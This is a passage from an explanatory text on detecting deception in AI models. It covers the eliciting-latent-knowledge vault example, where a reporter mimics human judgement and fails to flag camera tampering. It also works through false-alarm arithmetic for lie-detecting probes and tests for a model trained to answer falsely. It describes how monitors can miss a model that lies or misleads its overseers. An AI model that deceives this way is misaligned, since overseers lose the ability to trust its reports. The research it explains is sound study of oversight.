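Training a system to report another system's internal states raises a further problem, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains with the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system guards the diamond by predicting what a camera will show after each action the system could take. If a robber is going to tamper with the camera, an accurate prediction has to take the tampering into account, so the system must contain information about it somewhere. The developers add a "reporter", which reads the system's internal states and answers questions about the diamond. They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the right answer.

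There are two ways to do well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the system represents into human language. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video.

| Is the diamond still there? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches it, and the video shows it in place | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view of the camera | No | No |
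| A robber takes it and makes the camera show it in place | No | Yes |

Only the last situation separates them, and it cannot be in the training set, because people watching the video would label it wrongly. If such a situation were included by mistake, its label would favour the human simulator, which makes the same mistakes people do. The developers could open the vault and check, but that would help only with tricks that somebody eventually discovers. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to look for similarities between the reporter and a model that predicts human behaviour.

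A probe trained on labels supplied by people may have learned to predict what people would say. Suppose the probe for the shop's chatbot is a human simulator of this kind. If it scores the heater as unsafe, that shows only that people would think the heater unsafe. Agreement between the probe and the chatbot would be just as uninformative, because developers also train chatbots to give answers that people approve of.

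### How many of a probe's flags are right

Even a probe that does read the model's own view of the truth makes mistakes, and these matter more when real conflicts are rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 answers truly conflict with the model's internal state, and that a probe errs 5 per cent of the time on both kinds of answer. It flags 19 of the 20 real conflicts, but it also flags 49 of the other 980 answers. Only 19 of its 68 flags are right:

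19/(19 + 49) ≈ 28%

Reducing false alarms is usually the most effective improvement. One well-known probe was supposed to catch at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers while flagging only 1 per cent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in how its developers had set the threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73 per cent of deceptive answers. At that rate, it would flag about 15 of the 20 conflicts and 10 of the other answers, so about 60 per cent of its flags would be right.

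Researchers could instead apply a second probe to the 68 flagged answers. If the second probe was also wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently of the first, it would still flag 18 of the real conflicts and only two or three of the false alarms. But different probes often make the same mistakes, as the test with brackets showed. A behavioural test, such as asking the question again when the system has no reason to mislead, is more likely to catch the first probe's errors.

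The number of flags is also a poor guide to whether there are any conflicts at all. If the probe's error rate were 6.8 per cent instead of 5, the probe would produce the same 68 flags from 1,000 answers with no conflicts. Researchers would have to know the error rate very precisely to tell these situations apart, and a rate they measured on one kind of lie may not hold for another.

### A model that answers the wrong way round

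In another invented case, developers train a model on yes-or-no questions about ordinary facts until it answers every one incorrectly. It says "no" when asked whether Paris is in France and "yes" when asked whether Paris is in Peru. The model may believe these falsehoods, it may be lying, or it may use "yes" to mean no and "no" to mean yes, in which case it is telling the truth. The table shows how each kind of model would behave on tasks outside its training.

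| Task | It believes the falsehoods | It lies consistently | It uses "yes" to mean no |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Paris in France or Peru?" | "Yes" | "Yes" | "No" |
| "Which country is Paris in?" | "Peru" | "Peru" | "France" |
| "Was your last answer true?" | "Yes" | "Yes" | "No" |
| Reading a notice: "Open on Sundays? Yes" | Takes the shop to be open | Takes the shop to be open | Takes the shop to be closed |
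| Planning a tour of France when it has no reason to mislead anyone | Leaves out Paris | Includes Paris | Includes Paris |

The question about France or Peru is useful because someone who thought that Paris was in Peru would have to say "yes". A model that says "no" has contradicted itself if we take its words at face value. But if it uses "yes" to mean no, its answers are all consistent, like the plans of Ravi, who swapped north and south.

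The tour separates false belief from lying, just as the investments do for the uncle who is always wrong about shares. Anyone who knew about the model's training could learn geography by reversing its answers, as the nephew does with his uncle's advice. Reversing the answers would work whether the model was sincere, lying or speaking in code, so its success does not show which.

Smolin and Wilder's method could combine many such tests. If a single degree of belief predicted all the model's choices and bets in the usual way, but predicted its yes-or-no answers with the sign of β reversed, that would be strong evidence that the model did not believe what it appears to assert. The closest experiments also suggest that a model can give answers it does not believe. Von Klinski and colleagues told models to answer questions incorrectly, and found that the models then assigned the wrong answer a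 probability of more than 99 per cent. But in a similar test, where earlier examples had made false answers more likely, their probe still separated true answers from false ones perfectly.

The model may not fit any column of the table. It might say "France" when someone asks which country Paris is in, include Paris in the tour and read the notice as anyone else would, but still get every yes-or-no question wrong. This seems the most likely result if its training covered only such questions. The model would not believe the falsehoods. It also would not take "yes" to mean no, because it understands the word when someone else uses it. Smith and colleagues mention another possibility for models that give wrong answers in response to a trigger: training may change which answer they take to be "right". The model here might likewise treat yes-or-no questions as a game of opposites, in which saying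 "no" about Paris is a correct move and not a claim about where Paris is.

A researcher could test whether a model that gives incorrect answers is trying to mislead by telling it that the listener knows about its training and will believe the opposite of whatever it says. A model that wanted the listener to believe something false would then have to start giving correct answers, while one that had learned a reflex or a game would keep giving incorrect ones.
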